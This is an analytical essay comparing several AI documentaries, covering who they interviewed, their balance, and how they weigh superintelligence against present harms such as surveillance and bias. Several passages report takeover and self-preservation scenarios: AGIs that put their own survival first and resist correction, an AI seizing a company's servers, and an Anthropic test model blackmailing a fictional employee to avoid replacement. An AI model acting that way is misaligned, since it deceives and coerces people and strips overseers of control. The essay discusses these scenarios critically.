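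Ny Tid writes that Maven taught drones to select human targets. In the film's milder description, the software found objects in video and people still decided what to attack. But Hessen Schei moves quickly from Maven to autonomous weapons, and one speaker says that once the hardware exists, all that remains is to "flip a switch". At that point, only policy prevents a machine from choosing whom to kill, and a president can change policy overnight.

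The film's strongest evidence of oppression comes from China. A human rights researcher describes the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing program in the Xinjiang region that produces lists of people for political re-education. Residents pass through checkpoints and body scanners and have QR codes outside their homes. The researcher says 13 million Turkic Muslims live like this. The passage on China's social credit system is less reliable. It suggests that every citizen has a single rating, but in 2019 the system still consisted of separate blacklists and local trials.

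Jack Poulson, a researcher, resigned from Google over Dragonfly, its plan for a censored search engine in China. In the film, he reads from his resignation letter and says he first asked his managers about the project and got no proper answer. None of the speakers mentions how these two disputes ended, though they are the film's best examples of people changing what a powerful company did with AI. Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew its Maven contract, and it had abandoned Dragonfly by July 2019, four months before the premiere.

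In the closing minutes, several speakers call for regulation and international governance. One of them says AI can't be a "rights-free zone". This is probably Alston again, since he used almost the same phrase in a report to the UN in October 2019.

### Schmidhuber's stepping stone

Jürgen Schmidhuber thinks regulation is impossible. He says scientists are too curious to obey it and armies will ignore it because they are afraid of falling behind. IDFA's programme calls him "the father of AI", a title several other people could claim. His best-known achievement, with Sepp Hochreiter, is long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network that can retain information over a long sequence such as a sentence. Schmidhuber says it runs on almost a billion iPhones and over two billion Android phones.

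Schmidhuber sees these products as by-products. Since boyhood he has wanted to build something that learns to become smarter than he is, so that he can retire. One of his methods is *artificial curiosity*. In his research, a machine gets a reward when its predictions improve, so it looks for things it can still learn about. It ignores familiar things and random noise because it can't get better at predicting either. Schmidhuber compares this to a baby finding out how gravity works. He says an AI must be able to invent its own tasks to become very smart, but that it is "really hard to predict" what such an AI will do. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants AI to be both capable and safe, and Hessen Schei doesn't ask him about it.

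She does ask Schmidhuber whether he feels much responsibility. "Not really," he says, and compares himself to Einstein's parents, who couldn't have predicted what their son would do. But Einstein's parents had no special reason to expect danger, while Schmidhuber has just said that his machines will be hard to predict. We hold people responsible when they knowingly release something they can't control. Schmidhuber also plans to make a million copies of robots that have learned to assemble smartphones and sell them, which Einstein's parents couldn't do with their son.

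He then describes himself as "a little stepping stone in the evolution of the Universe towards higher complexity". He says humans aren't the crown of creation and AI will travel to places where we can't follow, which he finds beautiful. Even if he is right about where evolution is heading, a more complex universe isn't necessarily a better one, and the people it would displace might reasonably object.

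Many of the speakers in iHuman claim that nobody can stop AI. Ny Tid thought Hessen Schei should have challenged this claim, which the newspaper called a "dangerous half-truth" that might become self-fulfilling. Competition between armies makes AI hard to restrain, but not impossible. Scientists were also curious about cloning humans, yet most countries with the necessary expertise have banned it.

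### Sutskever and the road

Ilya Sutskever is the more worried of the two. Fortune (2015) named him as OpenAI's research director when the laboratory opened, and he later became its chief scientist. His University of Toronto page, *Ilya Sutskever*, also lists him as a co-founder. He led research at OpenAI but didn't run or own it. Reviewers often got his role wrong. A Take One Cinema review called him lead scientist at Musk's company, though Musk had left by then, and Taylor (2020), in *iHuman (2019)*, called him a "psychographic specialist", which sounds more like a description of Kosinski.

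Sutskever expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that does every job better than humans. He says the first AGIs will be huge data centres using as much energy as ten million homes. He thinks AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships", but he also fears what AGIs might do on their own behalf. He says they won't hate us. Humans love animals, he says, "but when the time comes to build a highway", we don't ask the animals for permission. He expects AGIs to treat us the same way by default.

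Musk makes a similar point with a road and an anthill in Paine's film, but Sutskever adds that even affection for animals may not protect them. Suppose a road brings its builders a benefit B and does harm H to animals, and the builders give that harm a weight *w*. They build the road if B is greater than *w*H. A builder who hates animals has a negative *w*, an indifferent one has a *w* of zero, and one who loves them has a positive *w*. If B is large enough, all three build the road. An AI's concern for people therefore has to be strong enough to outweigh its other goals.

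The comparison rests on unargued assumptions that AGIs will have large projects of their own and enough power to carry them out. Sutskever describes one possible project when he says it is "pretty likely" that solar panels and data centres will cover the whole surface of the earth, but he doesn't explain why people would let this happen.

Sutskever also has to explain why AGIs would put themselves first. He says that if people don't program the first ones correctly, natural selection will favour systems that "prioritize their own survival above all else". Natural selection works on things that vary and make copies of themselves. But so far, developers decide which AI systems to copy, and they would normally delete one that resisted them. Selection for survival could begin if AIs spread without permission, or if companies kept using systems that had become difficult to switch off. Either is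 possible, but Sutskever doesn't argue in the film that either will happen.

People also sometimes consider animals when they build roads. Some countries require builders to study the effects on wildlife, and some roads have bridges for animals. This is only mildly reassuring, because the animals had no say in those rules and depend on our goodwill. But most of them survive the road, so the comparison illustrates humanity losing control over its future better than it illustrates extinction. Take One Cinema understood it in roughly this way, as a future in which AI likes and looks after us but doesn't consult us.

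Sutskever proposes giving the first AGIs the right goals and having several countries build them together. He says competing teams would have less time to make sure their AGI cared about humans. He doesn't say how to give an AGI the right goals or how to persuade rival countries to cooperate.

### Good access, too much gloom

iHuman had a Tomatometer score of 60% on Rotten Tomatoes in April 2026, based on only five reviews. If one more of the five had been positive, the score would have been 80%. All five extracts on the page are complimentary, even though two of the reviews must have counted as negative.

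Critics mostly praised Hessen Schei for getting such people to talk. Cath Clarke gave the film three stars out of five in the *Guardian* and called the "range and calibre" of the interviews Hessen Schei's "real coup". Taylor gave it four stars and admired her "impressive access".

The usual complaint was that the film is doom-laden. Clarke called it an "apocalyptic package", and Halifax Bloggers' *#LDF2020 Review — iHuman* (2020) criticised its "dour doomsaying" and said it had too much theory and too few real examples. The film is gloomy, especially with its ominous music. But it covers Xinjiang, Palantir and Project Maven in some detail, so the complaint about examples is unfair. That complaint better fits the parts with Schmidhuber and Sutskever, who talk almost entirely about the future.

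Cinemabang found the film one-sided and thought a closing caption about Google and Facebook refusing to comment only made this more obvious. Hessen Schei is hardly to blame for their refusal. She also includes enthusiasts, such as Schmidhuber and a Chinese entrepreneur who is delighted that 300,000 developers use his company's facial recognition platform. But she includes no one who doubts that AGI is coming, although Sutskever himself mentions that many experts are sceptical.

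Reviewers disagreed about whether the film includes a call to action. One Room With A View said it has "no call to action" and leaves viewers feeling powerless. 500 Days of Film described it as "an urgent call to action" for people to talk about technology, and found some hope in the closing remarks about regulation. Those remarks are too vague to be of much use, since nobody proposes a particular law or treaty. They also come after Schmidhuber says that regulation won't work.

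### The second life of the Sutskever interviews

On 2 November 2023 the *Guardian* released *Ilya*, a short film made from Hessen Schei's interviews with Sutskever. It had about 650,000 views on YouTube by May 2024. The newspaper's description, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, dates the interviews to between 2016 and 2019, "as he was developing the chat language model", though ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. The film combines the interviews with 2023 news reports about ChatGPT and an open letter asking for a pause in AI development, so Sutskever seems to be responding to events that happened after he was interviewed.

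The short also has a different focus. Hessen Schei's film is about who controls AI, but the short leaves out Palantir, Project Maven and Xinjiang and portrays a man who fears that nobody will control it.

Fifteen days later, Sutskever and other members of OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The next day Mollman (2023), in *Who is Ilya Sutskever*, asked why Sutskever was so worried about superintelligence "going rogue". Sutskever soon changed his mind and supported Altman's return. Manning's preview of a book on AI describes how "What did Ilya see?" became a popular question, as if he had discovered something frightening in the laboratory.

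The interviews count against that idea, because Sutskever's fears were older than anything he could have seen in 2023. He had compared humans to animals in the path of a road by 2019, when OpenAI's most impressive language model could do little more than write a plausible news story. His fears may still have influenced his vote, but Yu (2026), in the Chinese-language article *Nvidia Spent $5 Billion on Ilya Sutskever, the Father of GPT*, attributes the vote to a loss of trust in Altman's leadership.

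Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that planned to release no products until it had built a safe superintelligence. In July 2026 Nvidia invested in the company ($5 billion, according to Yu), which should increase its computing power about tenfold. Sutskever's warning in *iHuman* about competing teams now applies to his own company. Having no products protects it from some commercial pressure, but that may not last, as Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that it might soon reveal one.

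He has also become less confident that bigger computers will be enough. In *iHuman* he says that computers for neural networks may become 100,000 times faster within a few years, and that too few people have realised this. In a November 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that AI models generalise "dramatically worse than people", meaning that they cope badly with situations unlike their training, and that progress now depended more on new research. This affects how soon an AGI might arrive, but not whether it would ask our permission before doing things that affect us.

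## Whom did the films interview, and who was left out?

AI researchers such as Sutskever are the largest professional group in the four films, with 22 of the 92 interviewees. Only four interviewees are rights advocates, and all four appear in *iHuman*. None of the directors interviewed anyone who had lost a loan, a job or their freedom because of an AI system.

### Counting the speakers

The table uses one published cast list per film: an online cast page for *Lo and Behold*, Plex for *AlphaGo*, Anderson (2018) in *From the Laptop Down* for *Do You Trust This Computer?*, and Video Detective for *iHuman*. It counts each person once per film, under the work the film mainly features them for. It leaves out directors, duplicate entries and archive footage. The numbers in brackets show how many were women, judging by names and press coverage from the time.

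| Occupation | *Lo and Behold* | *AlphaGo* | *Do You Trust This Computer?* | *iHuman* | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI or robotics researcher | 4 (0) | 5 (0) | 8 (0) | 5 (1) | 22 (1) |
| Company founder, executive or investor | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 6 (2) | 1 (0) | 9 (2) |
| Journalist or author | 0 | 1 (0) | 7 (0) | 3 (1) | 11 (1) |
| Official or soldier | 0 | 0 | 1 (1) | 1 (0) | 2 (1) |
| Rights advocate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
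| Person affected | 9 (7) | 2 (0) | 0 | 0 | 11 (7) |
| Other (mostly scientists, doctors and Go players) | 14 (2) | 9 (3) | 4 (0) | 6 (3) | 33 (8) |
| Total | 28 (9) | 18 (3) | 26 (3) | 20 (6) | 92 (21) |

Some of these choices are debatable. Jerry Kaplan and the screenwriter Jonathan Nolan count as authors, and so does Peter Singer, who writes about war and isn't the philosopher. Herzog's list lacks Sebastian Thrun, Hessen Schei's lacks Hao Li, Jack Poulson and Věra Jourová, and Paine's lacks Selmer Bringsjord and someone called Smolan, who speak only in the opening montage. DocPlay names 27 people for Paine's film because it counts Alexander Nix of Cambridge Analytica, who appears only in old footage. IMDb credits 42 people for *AlphaGo*, including several more DeepMind researchers.

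Five people each appear in two of the films. Musk and Thrun spoke to Herzog and Paine, while Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Michal Kosinski spoke to Paine and Hessen Schei. Directors who interview the same person can repeat the same mistake. Kosinski gave both Paine and Hessen Schei the same exaggerated figure for the height of a day's data printed on paper, and neither seems to have checked it.

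The two earlier films each drew their researchers from a single institution. All four in Herzog's *Lo and Behold* were at Carnegie Mellon. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2016) advertised a screening there at which three of the film's interviewees would take questions. All five researchers in Kohs's *AlphaGo* worked for DeepMind. The best sceptical line IMDb records from an outsider in that film is by Andrew Jackson, a Go commentator, who says that if DeepMind could write code without bugs, that would be bigger news than AlphaGo.

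Women make up 23% of the total, but a third of them are in the films because something happened to them, compared with four of the 71 men. The only woman in the row for AI researchers is Eleonore Pauwels, who studied AI policy at the United Nations University. *iHuman* has a higher share of women than Paine's film, with six out of 20. But the British Council lists three men, Schmidhuber, Sutskever and Kosinski, as the film's principal cast, and an early proposal on Good Pitch described a film told "through the voices of the AI industry".

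The row for people affected is misleading too. Herzog's nine are the Catsouras family, two people who moved to Green Bank to escape wireless signals, and two recovering internet addicts, none of whose troubles involve AI. Kohs's two are Lee Sedol and Fan Hui, who agreed to play. In Paine's film, the surgeon Enrique Jacome comes closest to being a person affected by AI, since he has forgotten how to operate without a robot. Hessen Schei covers Xinjiang through a Human Rights Watch researcher, who describes what residents told the organisation. Hessen Schei had a good reason for this, because a Uyghur who spoke on camera could have put relatives in danger. It would have been easier to find an American whom the police had stopped because of a prediction, or one of the immigrants whom Palantir's software helps officers to trace.

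### What the speakers sell

Vice's critic did not mind Paine interviewing executives, but objected that he never asked them about their own companies. The film shows Rana el Kaliouby with the schoolchildren but doesn't mention that her company, Affectiva, was developing its emotion-reading software to target consumers more effectively and, as the critic put it, sell them more Coca-Cola. Sean Gourley talks about AI putting millions of people out of work, but Paine doesn't ask him about the algorithms he worked on before founding Primer, which predicted insurgent activity in Iraq, or about Primer's first customers, which included Walmart and In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm.

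The critic's broader complaint is that most of the speakers treat the future of AI as inevitable, although they are among the people best placed to change it, and the film doesn't explain why it had to happen this way. Paine ends with a caption about the lack of regulation, but he could have asked the industry leaders he interviewed how regulation would work and what their own businesses were doing to prevent the future they described. The critic suspects that many of them cared most about making money, despite the open letters they had signed. The critic also argues that AI can't yet choose its own goals, so machines that behave like ruthless capitalists have learned to do so from the people who made them.

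The film's dialogue list supports the complaint about both companies. El Kaliouby says people are building her technology into "health apps, meditation apps, robots, cars", and doesn't mention advertisers. Gourley mentions the CIA once, as one of several organisations that collect data about the world. He also says whoever has the best AI will probably dominate the planet. He may well believe this, but a company with customers in intelligence would also want people to believe it. Hessen Schei, by contrast, presents In-Q-Tel's early investment in Palantir as a reason to worry about the ties between spies and Silicon Valley.

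Vice's suspicion about money fits some speakers much better than others. About 11 of Paine's 26 speakers ran, advised or worked for companies developing AI, including researchers such as Andrew Ng and David Ferrucci, who had both started companies by 2018. The rest are mostly academics, doctors and writers, who had less to gain. *iHuman* has the same problem. Hao Li, the chief executive of Pinscreen, a company that makes digital faces, warns about deepfakes in the film, but no one mentions his business. AllMovie credits him under the company's name.

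Musk's interests are more complicated. When Herzog's film reached Sundance, OpenAI was six weeks old, and Saville Productions' *Magnolia Pictures Lands Werner Herzog’s Internet Revolution Documentary ‘Lo and Behold’* still introduced him as a co-founder of PayPal and Tesla. In Paine's film he calls DeepMind a possible "Trojan Horse", and nobody mentions that he had helped to set up OpenAI, a competitor. He says DeepMind's AI has administrator-level access to Google's servers to save energy, and that a small software update could let it take control of the whole system and look at everyone's data. He gives no evidence for this, and software that adjusts the cooling in a data centre doesn't normally need access to personal data.

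Shivon Zilis was a director of OpenAI and had worked for Neuralink since 2017, so she and Musk were both recommending the kind of product that their own company, Neuralink, was trying to build. Nobody in the film says either organisation's name. The dialogue list doesn't show whether a caption named them, because it records captions with dates and places but gives speakers' names without job titles. Even if a caption told viewers where Zilis worked, it is unlikely to have explained that Musk had co-founded OpenAI and owned Neuralink.

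Paine is more open about the Future of Life Institute. Before the private dinner scene, the reporter John Markoff explains that technologists worried about human extinction have funded the institute, so viewers know roughly what kind of gathering it is.

### Should people trust insiders who sound the alarm?

Paine could reply that the people who build AI know it best and have every reason to praise it, so if they are frightened anyway, the public should pay attention.

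Russell and Ng can explain what a neural network does, and few outsiders could have told Ng's story about the cat detector. But building AI doesn't make anyone an expert on its effects. Paine also relies on James Barrat, who isn't a researcher, to forecast AI's effect on jobs, and on the blogger Tim Urban to explain its effect on the 2016 election. An economist and a political scientist would have been better witnesses. None of the four cast lists includes an economist, although three of the films discuss machines taking people's jobs.

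The second half depends on what a speaker stands to lose by giving a warning. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is very dangerous, then hears a speaker warn about it. If the viewer believes this speaker would give the warning 80% of the time if the danger were real but only 10% of the time if it weren't, the viewer should now put the chance of danger at about 67%. If the speaker would warn people 60% of the time even without any danger, because warnings bring attention or customers, the chance rises only to 25%.

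Russell is closer to the first kind of speaker. He was telling his own profession that it was heading for disaster, and high-ranking officials visited him to argue for the weapons he opposed. Kosinski says in the transcript of *iHuman* that he has received death threats. Gourley is closer to the second kind. Musk falls in between, since stricter rules on AI could have hurt Tesla, but fear of Google helped OpenAI and fear of being left behind helped Neuralink. When an executive warns that AI may become all-powerful, the warning also suggests to investors that AI is worth buying.

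If Paine, the director, would have filled his film with worried people whether or not most experts were worried, then viewers can learn almost nothing about expert opinion from the interviewees' agreement. Their arguments may still be good, but viewers have to judge them on their merits, not by how many famous people make them.

### The sceptics and the bias researchers

Many AI researchers thought the fear of superintelligence was mistaken, and Paine interviewed one of them, Ng. In 2015 Ng said that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In Paine's film he talks about IBM's Watson, deep learning and the future of radiologists, and laughs about cats, but viewers don't learn that he disagrees with Musk about the film's central claim.

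Paine also had one side of a public dispute about superintelligence on camera and could have invited the other. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, surveyed fellows of the main American AI society. Of the 80 who answered, a quarter said superintelligence would never come and about two-thirds said it was more than 25 years away. Etzioni concluded that experts didn't see it as a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that he had asked when it would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, and that many people who expect it in 30 or 40 years still think it's worth preparing for. Their reply is convincing about the survey, but it doesn't answer the sceptics' other objection, that nobody can do useful safety work on machines whose design is unknown.

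The BBC had already put Nick Bostrom on television with Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, to discuss whether AI should excite or terrify people. Bryson posted her transcript of the discussion as *Newsnight 02/10/2014 10:30pm (live)* (Bryson, 2014). She has long argued that the danger comes from what people do with AI, not from machines with goals of their own. Kohs included Bostrom in *AlphaGo* but nobody to argue with him.

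The films also mostly leave out another important group, researchers who had documented biased algorithms. Hessen Schei partly fills this gap in iHuman. One of her speakers explains how biased arrest records feed back into policing, and she interviews Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who worked on making commercial AI fairer. But she does not follow a specific case or experiment that shows the bias.

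Shalini Kantayya did both in *Coded Bias*, which premiered at Sundance in January 2020, two months after *iHuman*. It begins with Joy Buolamwini, a Black researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Face-tracking software failed to detect her until she put on a white mask. She then tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. In her 2018 study with Timnit Gebru, the programs misclassified lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time, but one misclassified darker-skinned women 34.7% of the time. These findings didn't depend on predictions about the future, and the companies could check them themselves.

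Kantayya also filmed people affected by AI. Tenants in Brooklyn fight their landlord's plan to replace keys with facial recognition. A teacher in Houston describes an algorithm that rated him badly despite his awards. In London, police stop a schoolboy after a false match. Most of the experts in the film are women, including Zeynep Tüfekçi, who is also in *iHuman*. Such people were therefore available to interview, and some were easy to find. Buolamwini's study appeared two months before Paine's premiere, probably too late for him to use, but Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a popular book about harmful algorithms, had come out in 2016.

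Kantayya's choice of speakers is no more balanced than Paine's. She gives little attention to the benefits of AI or to people who fear losing control of it. But her main claim rests on a measurement, so it needs less balance than Paine's, which depends on forecasts that informed people disagree about.

### The AI Doc and its rival camps

Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell tried to include nearly everyone in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026). Roher, who was about to become a father, asks his interviewees whether this is a good time to have a child. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Connor Leahy expect catastrophe, while Peter Diamandis and Guillaume Verdon are enthusiastic about AI. Gebru, Deborah Raji and the linguist Emily Bender speak about the ethics of AI, a field of research that Paine left out. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic also took part. Mark Zuckerberg declined,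 and Musk agreed but never turned up.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, attacked the film in her Techdirt article *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*. False balance means presenting two views as equally credible when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one. She objected to putting the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li next to Yudkowsky, whom she described as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. She thought Roher made extreme people look moderate. He didn't tell viewers that Yudkowsky had said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, or that Leahy had called for a 20-year pause in AI development.

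She also examined Tristan Harris, a campaigner whom the film places between the pessimists and the enthusiasts. His organisation had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for work that included "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. The producers said Harris had approached them to discuss generative AI before they decided to make a film about it. *The AI Doc* ends with his call to action and a code that sends viewers to a website.

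This part of her case is strong. A film that presents someone as neutral should tell viewers who funds him, just as Paine should have mentioned Affectiva's advertising business.

The charge of false balance is weaker, because it assumes that the debate is already settled. Unlike climate-change denial, Yudkowsky's concern about extinction has support from leading figures in the field. The three chief executives in the film, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and so did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning. They could all be wrong, but Weiss-Blatt's mention of Harry Potter isn't evidence that they are. She also leaves out that Yudkowsky proposed the airstrikes to enforce an international agreement.

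Her factual complaints suggest a different fault, that Roher was too gentle with everybody. He let three interviewees' claims go unchallenged. In one exchange he asks whether anybody had taught an Anthropic model to blackmail a fictional employee, and Jeffrey Ladish, a safety researcher, says it learned to do that on its own. Viewers needed to know both that Anthropic hadn't told the model to do it and that the company had built a scenario that left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. Leahy says that selling a sandwich is more heavily regulated than developing AI, a claim much like Paine's closing caption. Weiss-Blatt replies that laws on consumer protection, discrimination and privacy already cover AI. They do, though most of them apply to how companies use AI, not how they develop it. Her last example is the journalist Karen Hao, who worries about the water that data centres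 use and has no connection to the pessimists.

Weiss-Blatt quotes other reviewers with similar complaints, including one who found the film "toothless" and another who wanted more pushback. Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, disagreed with her about balance, writing that Roher and Tyrell fully explore both sides and are more interested in starting a conversation than in reaching a verdict. His main complaint was that they asked too little about class and wealth. He doubted, for example, that every child would get the digital tutor that enthusiasts promise.

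The directors don't seem to have answered Techdirt. Roher comes closest to a defence in an Associated Press interview in Newsday, where he describes himself as "a proxy for everyone", an ordinary person trying to understand what is going on. That is a good reason to ask simple questions, but it doesn't explain why a team that spent almost three years on the film couldn't check the answers.

### Choosing speakers when experts disagree

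Whether equal time for each camp is fair depends on who defines the camps. Yudkowsky and Diamandis disagree about whether AI will kill people or make them live much longer, but both expect it to be enormously powerful, so someone who thinks both camps exaggerate would have been outnumbered two to one. One reviewer quoted in Techdirt thought that giving both camps so much time made the first half of *The AI Doc* resemble an overlong advertisement for the technology.

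Dividing the time according to how many experts hold each view has a different drawback, because it gives minority views little time even though they may be right. Even a small chance of extinction deserves more than a small share of a film about risk. Viewers also need to hear an argument in full to judge it, however few people believe it.

Directors would do better to choose speakers claim by claim. For each important claim, a director could look for the best-qualified person who thinks it is false and put that person's objection to whoever makes the claim. Paine would then have needed Etzioni on superintelligence and a labour economist on Barrat's job forecasts, but nobody to deny that the flash crash happened. His film would also have worked better as a warning, because Russell had good answers to some of the objections but never got to give them.

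Viewers also need to know roughly how common a view is. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which was available from 2017. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of machines surpassing humans would be extremely bad, on the level of human extinction. Paine could have put that figure in a caption to show viewers that most researchers were less certain of disaster than Bringsjord, and that few could rule it out.

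## How did the films weigh superintelligence against present harms?

The speakers in *Do You Trust This Computer?* spend about twice as long on present harms as on superintelligence, though critics remember it as a frightening film about machines taking over. But the film ends with superintelligence, and Paine sometimes connects the two subjects with an argument and sometimes only by cutting from one to the other.

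### Counting the pages

The Film Collaborative's dialogue list for Paine's film has 35 pages, enough to measure roughly how he divided his speakers' time among subjects. The table lists each page under the subject that takes up most of its speech. Page 16 is divided almost evenly between androids and weapons, and is counted under weapons.

| Subject | Pages | Number of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 6–7 | 2 |
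| Jobs, including the surgical robot | 11–12 | 2 |
| Autonomous weapons | 16–19 | 4 |
| The flash crash and Tay | 28 | 1 |
| News feeds, elections and profiling | 29–33 | 5 |
| **All present harms** | | **14** |
| **Superintelligence, loss of control and merging with AI** | 20–23, 27, 34–35 | **7** |
| **Everything else** (introduction, benefits, how AI works, androids, brain surgery, consciousness) | 1–5, 8–10, 13–15, 24–26 | **14** |

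Present harms take up 40% of the pages and superintelligence 20%. Without autonomous weapons, which were arguably not yet a present harm in 2018, present harms still take up ten pages and superintelligence seven. Seven is also a generous count, because it includes page 27, where Eric Horvitz spends most of the page talking about aeroplanes.

The count is only a rough measure of speech, because some pages hold more words than others, and it leaves out music and pictures, which matter a lot in this film. After Musk says "We have five years", Paine shows military tests by the United States, Russia and Korea, and soon afterwards a power grid going down. None of the speakers has said that a superintelligence would start a war or cut off the electricity. Paine later shows footage of the Nazis and other dictatorships just before Jonathan Nolan says that AI needn't be very smart to do great damage.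 These images make AI more frightening without giving any reason to think it would cause what they show.

The count also doesn't reflect where each topic appears in the film. Superintelligence fills four pages in the middle and the last two, so the film ends with Musk describing an immortal dictator rather than with Facebook.

Herzog and Kohs hardly weigh superintelligence against present harms. *Lo and Behold* shows victims of harassment, addiction and hacking, which come from people using the internet, and superintelligence comes up mainly in Musk's short speech about the hedge fund. *AlphaGo* has one brief conversation about long-term risk and even less about jobs or surveillance. Hessen Schei gives the most weight to present harms. Most of *iHuman* is about police forces, armies and technology companies, though Jürgen Schmidhuber and Ilya Sutskever discuss the more distant future, and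 she gives the closing minutes to people who want regulation.

### What connects the two subjects?

In *Do You Trust This Computer?*, Paine twice moves from smaller dangers to the largest one. He first goes from personal data to jobs, weapons and superintelligence, then from the flash crash to news feeds, elections and Musk's warning of an AI dictator. This order suggests that present harms will lead to superintelligence if nobody stops them.

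Two speakers give this idea some support. Tim Urban says AI keeps mastering new skills, and Horvitz expects it to progress as aviation did. But a factory robot, a news feed and a program that plays Atari games are separate products, and improving the robot's grip doesn't bring superintelligence any closer. Max Tegmark has a better reason to expect progress in many areas at once. He says that recent breakthroughs came mainly from much more data and much better computers, which would help almost any learning system. Paine uses this remark in the passage on personal data, about 15 pages before the argument it would have supported.

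The film's second shift from present harms to superintelligence comes when Nolan finishes the passage on profiling by comparing technology to a god that people can't slow down or stop. After a pause, Ray Kurzweil says that if God means unlimited intelligence, people can get closest to it by merging with AI. Nolan is describing helplessness and Kurzweil an ambition, so only the word "God" connects their remarks.

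The opening montage is similarly ambiguous. A news clip warns of an arms race in autonomous weapons, and then Selmer Bringsjord says, "They'll eventually be killing us." "They" could mean weapons that people send to kill other people, or machines that kill on their own initiative. The edit obscures this difference, on which most of the debate about existential risk depends.

Goals link present harms to superintelligence much more strongly. Jerry Kaplan's remark that computers relentlessly pursue their goals applies equally to the Facebook feed that Michal Kosinski describes, Musk's example of a hedge fund and Stuart Russell's example of a cure for cancer. In all three, the objective is misspecified.

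But the news feed supports only part of the case about superintelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, and almost any goal gives an AI a reason to protect itself and acquire resources. An AI that could improve itself might quickly become far more intelligent than people. It would then resist attempts to correct it, and it would be clever enough to succeed. The feed is good evidence that people specify goals badly, but it is no evidence that an AI would resist correction, because Facebook's engineers could change the feed's goal and the program did nothing to stop them. A company may keep a harmful goal because it is profitable, but that is a problem with the company.

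A medical example would have made the connection without raising the question of profit. Crawford and Calo (2016, in *Nature*) describe a system that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well for most of them, but its instructions to doctors were to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records the system learned from as people who had needed further care. Nobody wanted this result or made money from it, and an ordinary test of accuracy could easily have missed it.

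*iHuman* connects present harms to superintelligence through power, and this is the most convincing link between them. A dictator needs thousands of police officers and informers, some of whom may refuse an order or join a revolt. As cameras and software take over their tasks, fewer people are left who can refuse. The policing program in Xinjiang is already a step in that direction, and Sutskever's "infinitely stable dictatorships" would go further. No single step requires a superintelligence. The connection fails only when the AI itself becomes the ruler, like Musk's immortal dictator.

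Present harms could also make a later catastrophe more likely without causing it directly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI may worsen other existential risks. Paine had the material for such an argument. In his film, Nolan complains that Americans used to more or less agree on the basic facts and that Facebook has destroyed this agreement. A public that can't agree on facts would probably handle a deadly pandemic or a dangerous AI badly. Nobody in the film makes this connection, and the passage on Facebook moves on to Cambridge Analytica.

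### Hollywood's robots

Paine has good reason to show *Terminator*, *2001* and *WarGames* near the beginning, since Nolan blames films like these for the public's disbelief.

Later, Paine uses fiction to support his own warnings. The android in *Ex Machina* asks a man whether he is attracted to her, and Nolan then says that AI will be fantastic at manipulating us. A clip from *The Matrix* follows Sean Gourley's prediction that whoever has the best AI will probably dominate the planet. Paine shows ED-209, the armed robot from *RoboCop*, shortly before footage of real military robots, and between the two Nolan insists that this isn't just a question of science fiction. Viewers have just heard that such films dulled the public's judgement, so they might wonder why Paine uses so many of them.

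He could answer that fiction sometimes gets things right, as Arthur Conan Doyle did about submarines. ED-209 is a reasonable picture of an autonomous weapon, though Russell worries more about large numbers of cheap drones. The Terminator is a much worse picture of superintelligence because it shows machines waging war on people. Musk instead compares superintelligence to road builders who have nothing against the ants in their way.

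An experiment that the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young described for Good Authority provides some evidence about whether such images affect people. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which science fiction films and series they had seen and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half got the film questions first, so that killer robots would already be on their minds. This made no difference overall, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots". But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they got the film questions first.

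If Hollywood had inoculated the public, as Nolan claims, the people who had watched the most science fiction should have been the least worried. In the experiment they were the most worried, at least about weapons. That may not hold for superintelligence, which is harder to believe in. It also doesn't show that the films caused the worry, because people who already fear technology may choose to watch more of them.

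Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, found something closer to what Nolan describes. Between 2021 and 2025, they interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering. When they asked the students to describe a very bad future with AI, many thought of *Terminator* first. Few took the film as a prediction, but they thought milder versions of its problems could be real.

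The same students found good futures much harder to describe. They hoped for better healthcare or safety but gave few details, and could think of few films to help them. Paine offers little detail about good futures either. He covers the benefits of AI in about two pages near the beginning, and the most detailed future he describes at the end is merging with machines to avoid being left behind.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

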